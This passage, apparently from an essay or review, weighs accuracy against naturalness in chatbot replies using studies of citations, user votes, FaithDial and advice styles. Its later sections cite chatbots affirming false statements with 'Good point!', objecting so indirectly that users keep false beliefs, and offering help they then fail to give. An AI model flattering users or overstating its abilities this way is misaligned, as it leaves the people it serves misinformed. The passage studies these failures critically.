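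| System | Citations that support their statement | Statements fully supported by citations | Perceived usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 58.7% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 67.6% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 72.7% | 68.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 11.1% | 4.62 |

Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between citation reliability and perceived usefulness. The system with the most reliable citations seemed the least useful, and the one with the least reliable seemed the most useful. However, the correlation is based on only four averages, and the usefulness ratings span less than 0.3 points.

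Their explanation is that text copied from a web page is reliably supported by its citation but often doesn't answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied passages about biological evolution. People may therefore have penalised such answers for irrelevance rather than for accuracy. The study also measured attribution, not factuality.

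*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found a similar pattern. It collected 12,652 votes from people who asked their own questions and chose between two anonymous answers. Answers with more citations tended to win. In a sample of about 800 conversations, a program checked whether each cited page supported the claim. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). Between otherwise equal answers, one more unit of either kind on the study's scale corresponds to a rise in the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. These are correlations, so answers with many citations may also have been better in ways the statistical model left out.

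Researchers voting on answers to questions about scientific literature seem to be stricter judges. *SciArena* (2025) reports that its voters clearly preferred citations that supported the text, and that longer answers had less of an advantage than in Search Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of those votes, cast by 102 researchers who could open the cited sources. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a similar increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points.

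Voters don't always judge scientific answers carefully, however. On another platform for scientific answers, *OmniScientist* (2025) found that answers with more citations consistently scored higher, even when they discussed each reference only briefly. Answers that interpreted a few important works often lost.

### More faithful and more engaging

People sometimes find the more accurate chatbot more engaging. In *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) rewrote the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations to remove unsupported statements. They trained T5 on each version and had people rate 200 replies from each model. With the rewritten data, hallucinated replies fell from 55.8% to 23.2%, and engagement rose from 1.72 to 2.33 on a scale from 1 to 4.

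The raters scored engagement only for replies they had already judged faithful, so these averages leave out the hallucinated replies, which may have been the liveliest. The annotators who rewrote the conversations were also told to phrase things naturally, ask follow-up questions and keep the conversation moving, so the model was learning a better conversational style along with greater faithfulness.

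The improvement only partly carried over to other conversations. On Topical-Chat, the model trained on FaithDial hallucinated less than one trained on Topical-Chat itself (41.0% against 71.4%), but its engagement score was lower (2.20 against 2.56). On a collection of conversations about films, engagement rose from 1.57 to 2.14. Good examples can teach a model to be both faithful and engaging, but making a model more faithful doesn't always make it more engaging.

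### Liking an answer and benefiting from it

All these ratings record what people thought while reading, so they miss what people learn later about an answer's value, for example after repeating a wrong date from it in an essay.

In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) measured how much people liked advice separately from how much it helped them. They asked 98 people to judge whether 40 claims were true and let them ask for advice in one of eight styles. On average, accuracy rose from 56% before advice to 72% after it. The most popular style surrounded the relevant facts with distracting detail, and its gain of about 10 points wasn't statistically significant. Stating the evidence directly and leading the reader through it step by step both produced clear gains, but ranked in the middle for popularity.

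People's confidence rose after every style of advice, including those that didn't improve accuracy. Sabouri and colleagues call the study exploratory, and some of the differences between styles may come from the claims themselves, because each style had its own five claims. Still, the study is a direct example of people preferring advice that helped them less.

A chatbot's warmth may do less harm than misplaced trust in it. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people searched for information with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. When it was wrong, those who trusted it more gave fewer correct answers. Its warmth had no significant effect, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one in either direction.

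An accurate reply also doesn't help if the reader misses its point. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), people rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's reply to each. Some replies rejected the statement outright, and others affirmed the user before objecting indirectly. Most forms of objection didn't reliably convey that the statement was false. A reply can therefore leave its reader with a false belief even if every sentence in it is true. How a reply is written matters here, but the reader needs clarity, which may differ from what raters call natural.

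### The case for always putting accuracy first

Users notice and complain about stiff wording, but they usually miss a wrong date. Their votes and ratings therefore reflect style much more than truth, so weights based on them will undervalue accuracy. Always ranking accuracy above naturalness corrects for this, because no gain in naturalness can then make up for a false statement.

The problem with giving accuracy strict priority is that no gain in naturalness can ever outweigh a correct fact. A chatbot would have to give the exact capacity of the Stade de France even in a casual chat. It would also do best by saying almost nothing. A correction would count as a success even if it was so awkward that the reader misunderstood it.

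A defender can reply that the priority on accuracy should apply to what the user ends up believing. Rounding the stadium's capacity doesn't mislead a user who wants a rough idea. A clumsy correction that leaves the user misinformed fails on accuracy, and so does silence about something the user needed to know. This version is much more plausible, but it is no longer a simple rule, because someone has to decide which errors would mislead a user in a way that matters, and that depends on whether the question is about a drug dose or a stadium.

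### The case for weights that depend on the setting

Suppose a claim has a probability $p$ of being wrong, the user has a probability $a$ of acting on it, and acting on it if it is wrong would do harm $h$. A caveat that makes the reply stiffer at a cost $c$ is worthwhile if it would prevent the harm and

$$p \times a \times h > c$$

Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being wrong, and adding a caveat reduces the reply's naturalness by 0.1, in made-up units that also measure harm. If the claim is about a drug dose, the user might have a 50% chance of acting on it and the harm might be 100, so the expected harm is 10 and the caveat is worth adding. If the claim is about a film's release year, with a 5% chance that the user acts on it and a harm of 1, the expected harm is 0.01 and the caveat isn't worth adding. Giving accuracy the same weight relative to naturalness in both conversations would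 make either the film chat tedious or the medical advice dangerous.

People's preferences also vary with the setting. In Search Arena, longer answers had less than half as large an advantage on simple factual questions as on questions overall. Mehri and Eskenazi suggest adjusting the weights for each application, or even for each user.

But a general-purpose chatbot often can't tell what setting it is in. Someone chatting about a thriller may ask whether the hero could really have survived that many sleeping pills. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a check of 50 conversations, most of them about recommendations, feelings or general questions. Twelve replies made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. Two of the errors concerned health. One reply understated the risk of dying in pregnancy in the United States, and another attributed a recommendation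 on daily sugar intake to the wrong source.

A developer can answer this objection by setting the weight for each claim instead of each conversation, and keeping it high whenever the stakes are unclear. The claim about sleeping pills then gets a strict check even though the rest of the conversation is about a film. The chatbot will sometimes misjudge the stakes, but an unnecessary check usually only takes some time or makes a sentence slightly stiffer.

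Letting users choose the weights is harder to defend because they can tell when a reply is chatty but may miss its mistakes. In the same 50 conversations, two users picked the reply with the most mistakes, but users weren't always aware of such errors, so these choices are poor evidence that they would knowingly give up accuracy for a better style. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it hallucinated, but few people can do that on most subjects. It seems reasonable to let users set the tone and to keep a minimum standard of accuracy that doesn't depend on their votes.

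### The case for checking only factual claims

If a sentence makes no claim about the world, removing it makes the reply less natural without making it more accurate. Kamei and colleagues therefore propose exempting agreement, advice and personal opinions from the factual check. They argue that developers also judge a chatbot by whether people want to talk to it again, and that personal remarks help with this. Most questions in the 50 conversations weren't about facts, so much of ordinary chat may involve little trade-off between naturalness and accuracy. The proposal leaves open how much naturalness a correct fact is worth, but it reduces the number of sentences for which that question arises.

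Factual claims are often easy to mistake for the kinds of remark that the proposal would exempt. Kamei and colleagues' best classifier exempted "That means a bigger crowd", which reads like a passing comment but makes a claim that could be false. In two of the 50 conversations, the model said that it could help with a language-learning task and then failed to do it. Such an offer resembles a suggestion, which would be exempt, but the user relies on it being true. Even "Good point!", which makes no checkable claim, can mislead in reply to a false statement because it suggests that the statement is true.

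These cases call for a different test, which would exempt a sentence from checking unless a reader could form a false belief from it in context, whatever its grammatical form. "I'd love to help you practise Italian" would then need a check against what the chatbot can do, and "Good point!" against the statement it endorses. "It's still the best novel for a stormy night" would be exempt.

A checked sentence can also be kept. If the rewriting model left unverifiable opinions alone and changed only claims that the evidence contradicts or that the user might rely on, the developer could check any sentence they were unsure about exempting. Checking an opinion unnecessarily would use some computation but leave the wording as it was, which is better than exempting a false claim and leaving it in place.
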